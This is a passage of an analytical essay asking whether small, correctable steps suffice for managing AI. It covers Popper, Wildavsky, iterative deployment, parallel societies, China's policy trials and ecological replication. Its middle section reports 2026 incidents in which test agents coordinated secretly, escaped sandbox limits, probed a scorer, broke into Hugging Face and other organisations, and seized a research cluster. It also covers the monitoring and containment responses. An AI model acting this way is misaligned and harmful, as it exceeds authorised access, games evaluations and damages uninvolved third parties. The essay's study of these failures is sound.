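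Popper considers the objection that small experiments are unrealistic, because socialism in one village would show little about socialism in a modern country. He agrees about the village, but he thinks it is the wrong kind of small experiment because it rebuilds the whole of a tiny society. A new tax or a new type of life insurance changes one thing in an ordinary society, so the conditions are realistic.

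People can't always tell which changes are small. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when Popper wrote his main political works, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. If Popper could misjudge the scale of those experiments, AI companies and governments may well misjudge how large a change a new model will bring.

AI also makes it difficult to change one institution at a time. A school that adopts an AI tutor and a court that uses AI to summarise evidence are each taking a small step. But a capable new model becomes available to schools, courts, banks and armies in the same month. Thousands of piecemeal reforms can then add up to the kind of change that Popper warned against, even though nobody planned it.

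### Wildavsky's argument against forbidding trials

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky used similar reasoning against people who wanted to prevent even small steps. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* shortly after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he attacked the idea that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against mistakes. The steam engine, he said, would never have passed that test. First models are rarely reliable, and they become safer because people find the faults by using them, so fewer trials leave more faults in place.

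Forbidding a trial can cause deaths as well as financial losses. Contemporary Thinkers describes one of Wildavsky's examples, a ban on a slightly toxic chemical that people have used for many years. Manufacturers may replace it with a chemical that is less well understood and may be worse. Similarly, if a hospital refuses to try an AI system for reading scans, its doctors continue to make whatever mistakes they already make.

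Wildavsky distinguished *anticipation*, preventing harms before they occur, from *resilience*, the capacity to recover from unforeseen harms. He wanted a balance of the two. People can imagine endless harms, so guarding against all of them uses up resources needed when something unexpected happens. His later book *Searching for Safety* accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that resilience is usually the better strategy.

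The argument shows that banning a technology does harm, which the technology's opponents often leave out, but it doesn't show that this harm exceeds that of a first mistake. Wildavsky observed that a second generation cannot learn from the first if there isn't one. He meant this as a warning against stopping development, but it applies equally to an accident beyond the decisive point.

His version of resilience also depends on variety. He said he did not advocate nuclear power, would judge it like any other energy source, and would want to limit it if it were about to dominate the industry. A country whose hospitals, banks and power grid all rely on models from three or four companies would fail his test, even if it got there gradually.

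### Iterative deployment and "normal technology"

AI companies have also argued for small, correctable steps. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version because the company feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. Over the next nine months it released larger and larger versions and looked for misuse. It published the full version in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

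OpenAI later made gradual release a general policy, which it calls *iterative deployment*. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition gives the public and governments time to understand, adapt to and regulate AI, and lets people work out what they want while the stakes are still fairly low. He also said OpenAI would change its plans if the harms of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), the company said its caution over GPT-2 suited a world in which very capable AI arrives in one jump. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, from each of which it would learn how to make the next one safe. OpenAI earns money by releasing models, so it has a reason to favour this conclusion whether or not the conclusion is right.

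In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of an AI method from its use in products and from the spread of those products through the economy. The last stage is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and no company controls its pace. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and jobs around them. If AI spreads in the same way, society will have time to find and correct its faults. Like Wildavsky, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, and they warn that keeping AI in a few hands would create single points of failure.

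They have since clarified the limits of this position. Later in 2025, they published a guide to the essay, explaining that "normal" did not mean AI's effects would be minor or predictable. They then wrote a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do essentially all the mental work that people do, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. The two sides therefore disagree partly about when small steps will stop being enough.

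In 2026 developers again restricted initial access to their most capable models, mainly because those models had become so good at attacking computer systems. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations in September, and kept its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. A restricted release is a smaller first step than an open one, and gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. But it controls only what happens after a company decides to release a model, and the best-documented failure of 2026 happened before that decision.

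### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and meant each one to work alone without open internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

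Impossible tasks were part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how an automated scorer would mark their work.

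The important question for the small-steps view is how many chances OpenAI had to correct the problem. The dates below come from OpenAI's two published accounts, a summary and a longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another during training | Nobody intervened |
| 26 May | Gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | An internal team noticed around this time, but the incident leaders did not grasp its importance |
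| 27 June | Caused unusual activity on the research network | Staff traced it to the security test and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Disabled an internal service | OpenAI made repairs, then resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
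| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, connect the two attacks and begin containment |

OpenAI took 11 days to detect the renewed internet access and almost eight weeks to follow up properly on what its team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a company that had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. This is a bad result by the measure d/t, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands more agents while the original error was still uncorrected. Popper worried about governments that suppress complaints, whereas OpenAI had the information but did not get it to the people who could have used it.

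Hugging Face did better. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, though it did not yet know who was behind the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count this as resilience. They could also point out that OpenAI had skipped ordinary precautions. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in this test, and it later found that the instructions and software around its public products could make such break-ins more than a hundred times less likely.

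The slow diffusion they describe, however, gave no protection, because one company could run thousands of agents on its own computers without waiting for businesses to adopt a new product. Wildavsky expected pioneers to bear the consequences of their early mistakes, but some of the consequences of OpenAI's test fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

### What OpenAI changed, and what happened in September

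After the incident, which it called a "warning shot", OpenAI locked away the research model, paused one kind of training for models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned training run. It also tightened the isolation of its test systems. It required monitoring of models' reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, is given tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should now stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

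OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company had improved its methods using what it learned from the investigation, and an attack that has already been studied is easier to recognise than a new one. Outsiders have not confirmed that the changes work. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week in July, and did not examine the planned repairs. Because they had so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

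OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in another training run got past restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

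The September incident is evidence that the August repairs did not solve the underlying problem. Suppose someone in August gave the repairs a 50% chance of working, and put the chance of another escape within a month at 10% if they worked and 50% if they didn't. After the escape, Bayes' theorem lowers the probability that the repairs worked to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or about 17%. These figures are illustrative, but any reasonable ones would also lower the estimate.

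OpenAI's response seems to have improved. In July it allowed tests to resume within days of a serious compromise, while in September it stopped far more of its work after an incident that appears to have done much less harm. Shelving a model because of internal test results is also what advocates of small steps would want. The company may therefore have become better at stopping work without becoming much better at preventing incidents, although two incidents are too few to establish a trend.

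Companies other than OpenAI have had similar failures. In late July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, so some of its errors had gone undisclosed for months. Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

### Why successive steps are not replicates

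On the small-steps view, each step is another trial. But the steps are not replicates in the way that a fisheries agency's ten lakes are, because each step starts from the state the last one left, while what happens in one lake doesn't change the others.

The Hugging Face incident is a clear example of *carryover*, an effect that persists after its cause has gone. In early July, OpenAI repaired the damaged service and wiped the agents' first message board. But the research model had trained during the weeks when that board and the unauthorised internet access existed, and its agents soon built another board. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the system had increased during an earlier training run, and that training had reinforced them. The agents that started work on 8 July were therefore not a fresh trial of the repaired system.

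Carryover on a larger scale would come from the people and institutions that use AI. By the time a company releases its tenth model, schools may have changed their exams and employers may have stopped training junior staff. The tenth release is then a single observation of a new situation, in which a model enters a society that has already adapted to nine others.

This matters most if each step is more dangerous than the one before. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% for the first model and doubles with each new one. There is an 88% chance that the first seven releases all go safely, and that record would look reassuring. The chance that at least one of the next three ends in catastrophe is 68%.

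The dependence between steps can also make people safer. Popper compared the piecemeal reformer to an engineer whose latest machine incorporates corrections to many earlier ones. If every step removes more danger than it adds, a long record will make the next step look riskier than it is. So although a sequence of steps is a good way to improve a design, it is a poor measure of the design's safety. Popper also said that engineers can plan on a large scale only within the range of what they have learned piece by piece. A model with new abilities may lie outside that range.

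Steps can also be too small to learn from. Walters and Holling found that minor changes to a fishery may teach managers almost nothing, and a harmful change may be too small to notice. Suppose each new AI system makes a hospital's staff 2% worse at working without it, and the hospital's tests can detect only a fall of 5% or more. Managers who compare each test result only with the previous one will never detect the decline, even after 20 systems, when the staff have lost a third of their skill. They would detect it after the third system if they compared each result with the original level.

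### What a useful record of incidents would contain

A count of incidents would not show whether small steps are enough, because companies that monitor their models more closely will find more failures. The count also has to be compared with the amount of work agents do. If incidents rise from four a year to six while that work triples, the rate has halved, which is good news only if the incidents have not become more serious.

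Whether repairs last is more informative. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to determine whether particular training caused a model's misbehaviour, whether the misbehaviour emerged suddenly, and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. Before restarting, developers could also state which kinds of failure each repair should prevent and for how long. Repairs that held through several generations of more capable models would strongly support the small-steps view. If the same kind of failure kept coming back in a new form, as it did in September, developers would have been correcting symptoms.

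The record should also include who discovered each failure and when its first sign appeared. The view would be better supported if developers usually found problems before outsiders did and finished correcting them before starting the next model. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, which may be longer than a company is willing to wait. If companies regularly resumed work before they knew what had gone wrong, they would be taking small steps without the corrections that are supposed to make those steps safe.

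Developers can test their own reactions before a real incident happens. A company could have a separate team stage harmless break-outs at unannounced times, and publish how often staff met the 30-minute limit. It could repeat this hundreds of times, with different models and different teams on duty. Such drills are limited because people would have designed them, and in July the agents used flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

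## The view that several societies should develop in parallel

Successive AI models are poor replicates because each one arrives in a society that earlier models have changed. Societies that develop side by side partly avoid this problem. Suppose one country lets AI systems decide small court cases, another uses them only to advise judges, and a third keeps them out of court. Each can look at the other two to get some idea of how a different choice would have turned out. Some philosophers therefore want humanity to remain divided into societies that make different choices. The world would still go through the transition only once, but people could answer many of the smaller questions by comparing societies.

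### From experiments in living to a morally exploratory world

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this view in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people should be free to try different ways of life, which he called experiments in living, as long as they don't injure others, because practice shows what each is worth. He thought the state should collect the results and pass them on, "instead of tolerating no experiments but its own". Mill believed Europe had progressed because its nations and classes were so unlike one another. He worried that these differences were disappearing, since people increasingly read the same things and went to the same places.

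The American judge Louis Brandeis applied similar reasoning to governments. In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state could act as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". That assumption was safe for a law about ice, but it may not hold for policies whose harms can spread across borders.

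In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for any single society to be best for all of them, and that even if one were, nobody knows enough to design it. He proposed a framework in which anyone may found a community on any principles, and anyone may leave. Communities that made people miserable would lose members, and others would copy the ones that did well. A central authority would have only two roles, stopping communities from attacking one another and protecting the right to leave.

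The philosopher William MacAskill extends the idea to humanity's long-term values. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he warns that one set of values could become permanent, either because a single culture takes over or because someone builds an AI that enforces them. He would prefer a "morally exploratory world", in which many cultures and political systems coexist and better ones tend to win out over time. Free speech, fairly free migration and charter cities, which have different laws from the country around them, would help. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that moral progress is not a random walk, because the best arguments have some influence on what people believe, though he thinks it is weak.

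MacAskill connects this view to the *long reflection*. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* describes it as an extended period in which humanity avoids irreversible decisions and works out what it should do. The period would begin only after people had reduced existential risk to a very low level. If AI is one of the main risks, the long reflection could guide what humanity does after the transition but would start too late to help people get through it. Parallel societies could help with the transition itself only if they were already distinct when it began.

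### Hanson on cultural drift and the long reflection

The economist Robin Hanson also thinks the world has too few separate cultures, but for a different reason. In *Our Big Oops* he describes culture as a product of natural selection, which needs many varied cultures and enough pressure to weed out the badly adapted ones. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. When one of them drifted into harmful habits, war, famine or disease weakened it and its neighbours took its place. Those cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Hardly any culture dies out now, although conditions change much faster. Hanson makes an exception for technology and business methods, which firms can easily vary. He worries about norms that are hard for one person to change, and his best example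 is low fertility.

The idea of a single world culture is probably an exaggeration. *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had diverged overall, especially on tolerance and self-expression, but had become more similar among neighbouring countries. Fertility has nevertheless fallen in most of these countries, but urbanization, schooling and contraception could explain that without any merging of cultures.

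Hanson does not recommend splitting the world into many small, insular groups. He writes that this would help, but that it would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. *Paradox of diversity* gives a reason to expect less innovation. It describes societies as "collective brains", in which new ideas come from many people learning from one another, so cutting the connections would leave each group with fewer ideas to combine. In a later essay, *The End of Culture*, Hanson counts fragmentation among the "terrible or infeasible" options. He now prefers to steer culture deliberately, using more competent forms of government.

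He is harsher about the long reflection. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) he points out that many small choices, each reversible in principle, can add up within a few decades to a change that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger global coordination than preventing nuclear war, and he thinks it could fairly be called "world government". People would also get used to a static world. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block that, and the reflection might never end.

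This objection is strong against a reflection that forbids all irreversible change, but weaker against a ban on a few steps that would bind everyone, such as giving one AI system permanent control of all armies. Under such a ban, societies could keep changing in their own ways, sometimes irreversibly. Toby Ord, another proponent of the long reflection, favours something close to this in a passage that Hanson quotes. He would impose only the international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone's future.

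### How many independent societies there are

The world has about 195 countries, but they provide much less evidence than 195 independent trials would. Suppose each country's result has variance σ². If the results are independent, the average of N of them has variance σ²/N. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The effective number of units, meaning the number of independent ones that would give the same precision, is therefore

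N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between societies (ρ) | Ten societies are worth | 195 societies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 195 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of societies cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them, no matter how many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, going from ten societies to 195 adds almost nothing to the effective number. Ten societies with a correlation of 0.1 give an effective number more than twice as large as 195 societies with a correlation of 0.5.

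The same discount for correlation applies when every society succeeds. Ten independent successes lower the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to 26%, as calculated earlier. With a correlation of 0.5, 195 successes count as roughly two independent ones, and the bound is about 78%.

How much a comparison can show also depends on why the countries' outcomes are correlated. Countries without AI courts can help researchers subtract the effect of a shock that hits everyone, such as a worldwide recession. But if all the adopting countries use the same AI model, a fault in it affects only them. Comparing them with the others then shows what that model does and reveals little about AI courts in general. If every country has adopted AI courts, no country without them remains for comparison.

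Several things could push ρ up during the AI transition. Few countries can afford to train a leading model, so most will rent one or adapt a published one. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and a blockade or an earthquake there would slow AI everywhere. News of a scandal involving an AI doctor in one country can make patients in another refuse treatment. Markets also connect countries that have made opposite choices. If one country lets AI do its accounting, the price of accounting falls elsewhere, and accountants lose work even in a country that has banned the practice.

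Societies that buy AI models from different companies are less independent of one another than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four possible answers, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Two countries with rival suppliers may therefore be repeating much of the same experiment.

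### Farming began many times and industry once

The shift to farming is one transition with real replicates. After the last ice age, people began farming independently in several parts of the world, including southwest Asia, China, Mesoamerica, the Andes and New Guinea. Archaeologists recognise at least half a dozen such origins, and some count more than ten. Oceans separated the American farmers from those in Asia, so neither group could have copied the other.

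Farming began independently in several regions, so researchers can distinguish what usually follows it from what happened to follow it in one place. States arose in Mesopotamia, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes, which suggests that farming makes them more likely. But people in the New Guinea highlands farmed for thousands of years without forming states, so farming alone is not enough. If farming had begun only in Mesopotamia, researchers would find it much harder to tell whether it inevitably leads to states.

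Even these cases were not fully independent. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argued that the ice-age climate was too variable, and carbon dioxide too scarce, for farming to take hold anywhere. Conditions later improved everywhere, so the separate origins are weak evidence about whether people would have taken up farming in a different climate. They are better evidence about what farming led to, because the societies then developed apart for thousands of years, though the comparisons came too late for the first farmers to see.

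Industrialization began in Britain in the eighteenth century and spread from there. In 1790 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, built similar machines from memory in Rhode Island. Belgium, Germany and Japan also learned from British machines or engineers. Later industrializers made different political choices, so historians can still compare them, but people in all of them already knew that industrialization was possible and roughly how to do it. Historians still disagree about whether cheap coal, high wages or British institutions mattered most in starting the process, and they have no second, independent start to compare with Britain's.

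Two transitions are too few to establish a trend, but the difference between them fits the explanation that a change begins independently in several societies when it spreads slowly enough for them to discover it before it reaches them. Early farming took thousands of years to cross Europe, whereas a company can release an AI model to most of the world in a day.

### What China learned from 633 policy experiments

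A government can create variety deliberately, as China has done on a very large scale. Before making a policy national, the central government often tries it in selected provinces, cities or counties, which officials call going "from point to surface". *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) draws on 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identifies 633 such experiments, started by 98 central ministries and commissions. The experiments lasted a little over two years on average. About 46% of them did not lead to a national policy, so the government was willing to drop ideas that it had once thought promising.

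The choice of trial sites was much less impressive. China's main planning agency says that trial sites should be fairly representative of the country. Wang and Yang compared average income in trial sites and in other places in the year before each trial. For trials in counties or cities, they compared places within the same province. The trial sites were richer in 80.7% of the experiments. In about half of all experiments, the difference in either direction was statistically significant at the 10% level.

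Simple experiments that involved a single ministry were slightly more skewed towards rich places than complicated ones. This counts against one possible reason for starting in rich places, which is that they may have more capable officials, who can carry out a complicated policy properly and so give it a fair test. The bias was also greater where the government was less sure that it would adopt the policy, and so had most to learn.

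Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to the careers of the people involved. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22% more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one were no more likely to be. Cities joined more experiments when their leaders had better prospects of promotion. Patronage also mattered. When a new minister had previously worked in a province, the ministry assigned about 29% more experiments to that province. Places with recent unrest were less likely to be chosen, which may be prudent but removes some of the hardest cases from the sample.

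Local leaders also worked harder during a trial than afterwards. Counties running a trial spent about 5% more on the policy area being tested. When the policy became national, other counties did not raise their spending in the same way, so they adopted a cheaper version of the policy than the one tested.

The central government did not fully correct for any of this. Wang and Yang showed this using strokes of luck unrelated to a policy's quality. One was a rise in a county's income from land sales, which they predicted from the local terrain and national interest rates. If such a windfall doubled a trial county's land revenue, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national, because Beijing gave the policy some of the credit for the county's good luck.

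When the policies spread from the trial sites to the rest of the country, their estimated effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller on average. Among the places that had not taken part in the trials, those most like the trial sites gained the most.

One reform shows how a biased sample can hide a policy's harms. From 2003, more than 1,100 counties took part in a trial that freed them from the financial control of the city above them. The first counties were much richer than the rest, and richer counties gained from the reform. Poorer counties, most of which joined later, grew more slowly after it. If officials had stopped the trial after two years, they would have seen mostly the gains. Wang and Yang estimate that the average effect across the whole country would have been about zero, with gains in some counties offsetting losses in others. The trial ended in 2015, and the reform never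 became national.

Economists disagree about whether favouring strong sites is always a mistake. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) points out that Chinese trials are also meant to work out the details of a policy, which the central government often leaves to local officials. A capable city may find a workable version that weaker cities can then copy. This justifies developing a policy in a strong city, but not measuring its average effect there. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) reports simulations for Bangladesh in which the site with the largest predicted benefit was so unusual that a trial there would teach policymakers little about other places.

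The figures above come from a working paper, and the published ones may differ. The version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Wang and Yang (2025), keeps the three main findings about biased selection, extra effort and incomplete correction. None of these findings means that China would have done better without experiments, a question outside the working paper's scope.

With AI, societies will probably generalise too much from the results of enthusiastic early adopters. A rich country with good records and well-trained civil servants will probably be among the first to use AI to assess benefit claims. If the system works well there, a poorer country with incomplete records should still expect worse results. A better programme would include some poor and badly organised places from the start and fund them no more generously than later adopters.

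### Who pays for a failed experiment

China's fiscal trial was informative, but people in the poorer counties bore the harm. Local governments could volunteer, at least in part, in only about 40% of the experiments, and a local government's consent is not the same as its residents' consent. Mill had in mind the consent of individuals, Brandeis that of a state's citizens, and Nozick that of people who were free to leave.

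Korea is a harsher example. When the country split in 1945, the two halves shared a language and a history, and the north had most of the heavy industry. South Korea now produces more than twenty times as much per person as North Korea. The comparison is unusually informative, although it is only one pair and a war followed the split. But North Koreans cannot leave freely, and hundreds of thousands of them died in the famine of the 1990s. Nobody would run such an experiment so that others could learn from it.

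A right to leave would make AI experiments more acceptable, but children cannot use it, and adults need another country to take them in. Compensation might help with smaller losses. In the earlier example of ten lakes, trying the new policy on one lake has an expected loss of 0.08, while the information is worth about 0.47 a year across all ten. If the lakes were countries, the other nine could cover the volunteer's expected loss by giving up less than 0.01 each. Without such an arrangement, every country has a reason to wait for another to go first. Wang and Yang note that economists expect too few experiments in federal systems for this reason, and suggest that China's promotion contest may produce too many.

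### When one society outgrows or endangers the others

Societies that start out developing in parallel may not stay independent for long. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. One adopts AI quickly and grows by 10% a year, while the other is more cautious and grows by 2%. After twenty years the first economy is about 4.5 times as large as the second. The first country can buy the other's companies, attract its engineers and perhaps threaten it militarily. The cautious country may then adopt AI to avoid falling further behind, even if its people were happier without it. In that case, an observer who judged the experiment by which way of life had spread would wrongly conclude that adopting AI quickly was better for people.

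MacAskill and Hanson would see this outcome differently. MacAskill wants better values to win, and he suggests that international rules might have to keep any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law limits monopolies. Hanson wants cultures that survive and spread, because a culture that disappears can't achieve anything else. He expects that if present trends continue, small religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, could dominate the world within a few centuries. At that rate, a group would grow about 33,000-fold in 300 years. He also expects the winners to create a new monoculture, so selection for cultures that survive and spread would not keep the world diverse.

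Brandeis's condition that an experiment must not endanger the rest of the country is the hardest to meet. A local trial is pointless if its failure spreads to every country, as with the escaping fish, and having more independent societies can make such a failure more likely. If each of ten societies independently runs a 1% risk of causing a worldwide catastrophe, the combined risk is about 10%. With 195 such societies, it is about 86%. The risk would stay at 1% if they all used one system that either failed everywhere or worked everywhere, but they would then lose the independence that makes their results informative.

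Societies could limit the danger of developing in parallel by varying only those choices whose failures stay local. Countries could try different rules for AI in schools, courts and hospitals, while all obeying the same limits on systems that might escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Ord's minimal international rules would fit this arrangement. But nobody could learn whether the common limits were right by comparing countries, since no country would be trying anything else.

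### How much separation the view needs

Countries can develop in parallel and still trade, allow travel and publish the results of their experiments, as Mill wanted. They only have to keep separate whatever they are testing. A test of whether AI tutors harm children's ability to think for themselves, for example, would need some school systems without AI tutors, and others whose tutors use models that do not all share the same faults. Children in both groups could still watch the same films.

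The formula gives a rough target for ρ, the correlation between countries' results. It has to be slightly below 0.1 for 195 countries to provide as much evidence as ten independent ones. At 0.2, they provide as much as about five. Nobody has measured ρ for the effects of AI on whole societies, and it would differ between questions. Governments could estimate it for particular uses of AI, for instance by checking whether errors in AI decisions about welfare benefits occur in the same kinds of case in different countries.

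The separation also has to last until the results appear. Two years might be enough to compare rules for business permits, but a trial of AI tutors would have to last until the children were adults. Some societies would have to go without the tutors all that time, and parents there would see the exam results of neighbours who had them. If a government expects to give in to pressure from those parents after three years, it can't promise to keep the tutors out for the twenty that the trial needs.

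## The view that one unreplicated case can be strong evidence

If societies can't stay separate long enough to compare them, people may have to learn about AI from a single case. Ecologists have learned from single cases for decades, because they often have only one lake or forest to experiment on. They disagree about how much such an experiment can prove. Some think one well-chosen case, with good measurements before and after the change, can settle questions that no number of small laboratory trials could.

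### Hurlbert and pseudoreplication

The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert started the modern dispute by naming a common mistake in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984). He defined *pseudoreplication* as testing statistically for the effect of a treatment without replicating the treatment, or with replicates that are not independent of one another. For example, a scientist who adds fertiliser to one pond and takes fifty water samples from it commits pseudoreplication if she treats the samples as though they came from fifty ponds.

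Hurlbert shows the danger with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. One half of a field happens to have 52 beetles per square metre and the other half 50. A scientist sprays one half, counts the beetles in both and applies a standard test. With three samples from each half, there is a 6% chance that the test will wrongly show an effect. With 30 samples the chance is 16%, and with 300 it is 88%. Taking more samples makes the mistake more likely because it gives a more precise measure of a difference that existed before the spraying. If the scientist instead sprays many small plots chosen at random, the chance of a false result stays at 5% however many plots there are.

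The same problem arises when several aquariums share one pump or several companies rent the same AI model, because a single fault can affect them all.

Hurlbert examined 176 field experiments, most of them from the late 1970s, and found pseudoreplication in 27%. Among the 101 that used statistical tests to look for an effect, the figure was 48%. The mistake was most common in studies of small mammals, where replication is difficult, and least common in studies of freshwater plankton, where it is easy. The sample was not random, but it covered several leading journals. Even Ronald Fisher, who largely invented modern experimental design, made the mistake in 1923, when he tested for the effect of manure in a potato experiment where only one half of the field had received any.

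Hurlbert accepted experiments on a single lake, writing that replication is often impossible or undesirable at that scale and that one treated unit may be the best option. He objected to using a significance test to give the result an "unmerited veneer of rigor". He praised two projects as outstanding although they had no replicates and hardly any significance tests. In one, researchers cleared the trees from a valley at Hubbard Brook in New Hampshire, and in the other, they fertilised whole lakes in Canada.

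### How half a lake turned green

The Canadian experiments addressed a question with a lot of money at stake. By the 1960s, sewage and farm runoff were feeding thick growths of algae in many North American lakes. Detergents contained phosphates, so phosphorus was an obvious possible cause, but detergent makers and some scientists argued that carbon mattered more. Tests on bottles of lake water partly supported them, since adding carbon often made the algae grow.

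In 1969 the ecologist David Schindler and his team began adding phosphorus and nitrogen, but no carbon, to Lake 227, a small lake in northwestern Ontario whose water contained very little carbon. The lake still turned green, because the algae took carbon dioxide from the air. A small bottle holds too little water and air to show this properly, so repeating the test in a hundred bottles would not have corrected the error.

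The team still had to separate the effects of phosphorus and nitrogen. In 1973 they hung a plastic curtain across the narrow middle of another lake, Lake 226. They added carbon and nitrogen to both halves, but phosphorus only to the northeastern half. By the end of the summer, a bloom of algae covered the northeastern half, while the other half looked much as it had before. An aerial photograph shows a bright green basin beside a dark one.

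Canada had already begun to restrict phosphates in detergents, and in 1972 it had agreed with the United States to reduce the phosphorus entering the Great Lakes. The experiment made these existing policies much harder to oppose. Supporters of controls used the photograph widely, and many American states later restricted phosphates. The amount of phosphorus entering Lake Erie fell by more than half between the late 1960s and the 1980s, and the algae declined, although large blooms have since returned.

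The experiment used one lake, with one treated half and one untreated half. Under Hurlbert's rules, no significance test could show that phosphorus caused the bloom. Few people doubted that it did, because the halves had the same weather and history, the effect was very large, and carbon and nitrogen alone had failed to produce a bloom.

### The case for large experiments without replicates

Ecologists who defend large, unreplicated experiments argue that a process may work differently in a small container. In *The Power and the Pitfalls of Large-scale, Unreplicated Natural Experiments* (2016), Barley and Meeuwig say that practical and ethical obstacles rule out replication for the vast majority of large experiments. They want ecologists to learn more from big disturbances that are happening anyway. In *Humans are experimenting with the planet*, a popular summary in The Conversation, they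 doubt that anyone can recreate a coral reef in a 10-cubic-metre tank.

Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of experiments in ecology*, argues that choosing the right scale should always come before replication. In one experiment he discusses, scientists gave voles extra food in some enclosures and kept predators out of others. Both measures raised the number of voles in the short term. But extra food can raise numbers for a while even where predators set the long-term level, and removing predators can do the same where food sets it. So although the experiment had replicates, it could not show whether food or predators set the long-term level, and more replicates would not have helped.

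Oksanen also gives a formula that shows what an unreplicated experiment leaves uncertain. Let s be the probability that sampling error and random variation would produce the observed difference, and let l be the probability that some local cause other than the treatment would. The probability of seeing the difference when the treatment does nothing is then

p = s + l − s × l

If s is 0.01 and l is 0.2, p is about 0.21. Taking ten times as many samples might reduce s almost to zero, but p would still be about 0.2. Only knowledge of the lake can reduce l. Oksanen thinks experienced ecologists can sometimes agree that l is close to zero, in which case the statistics are enough.

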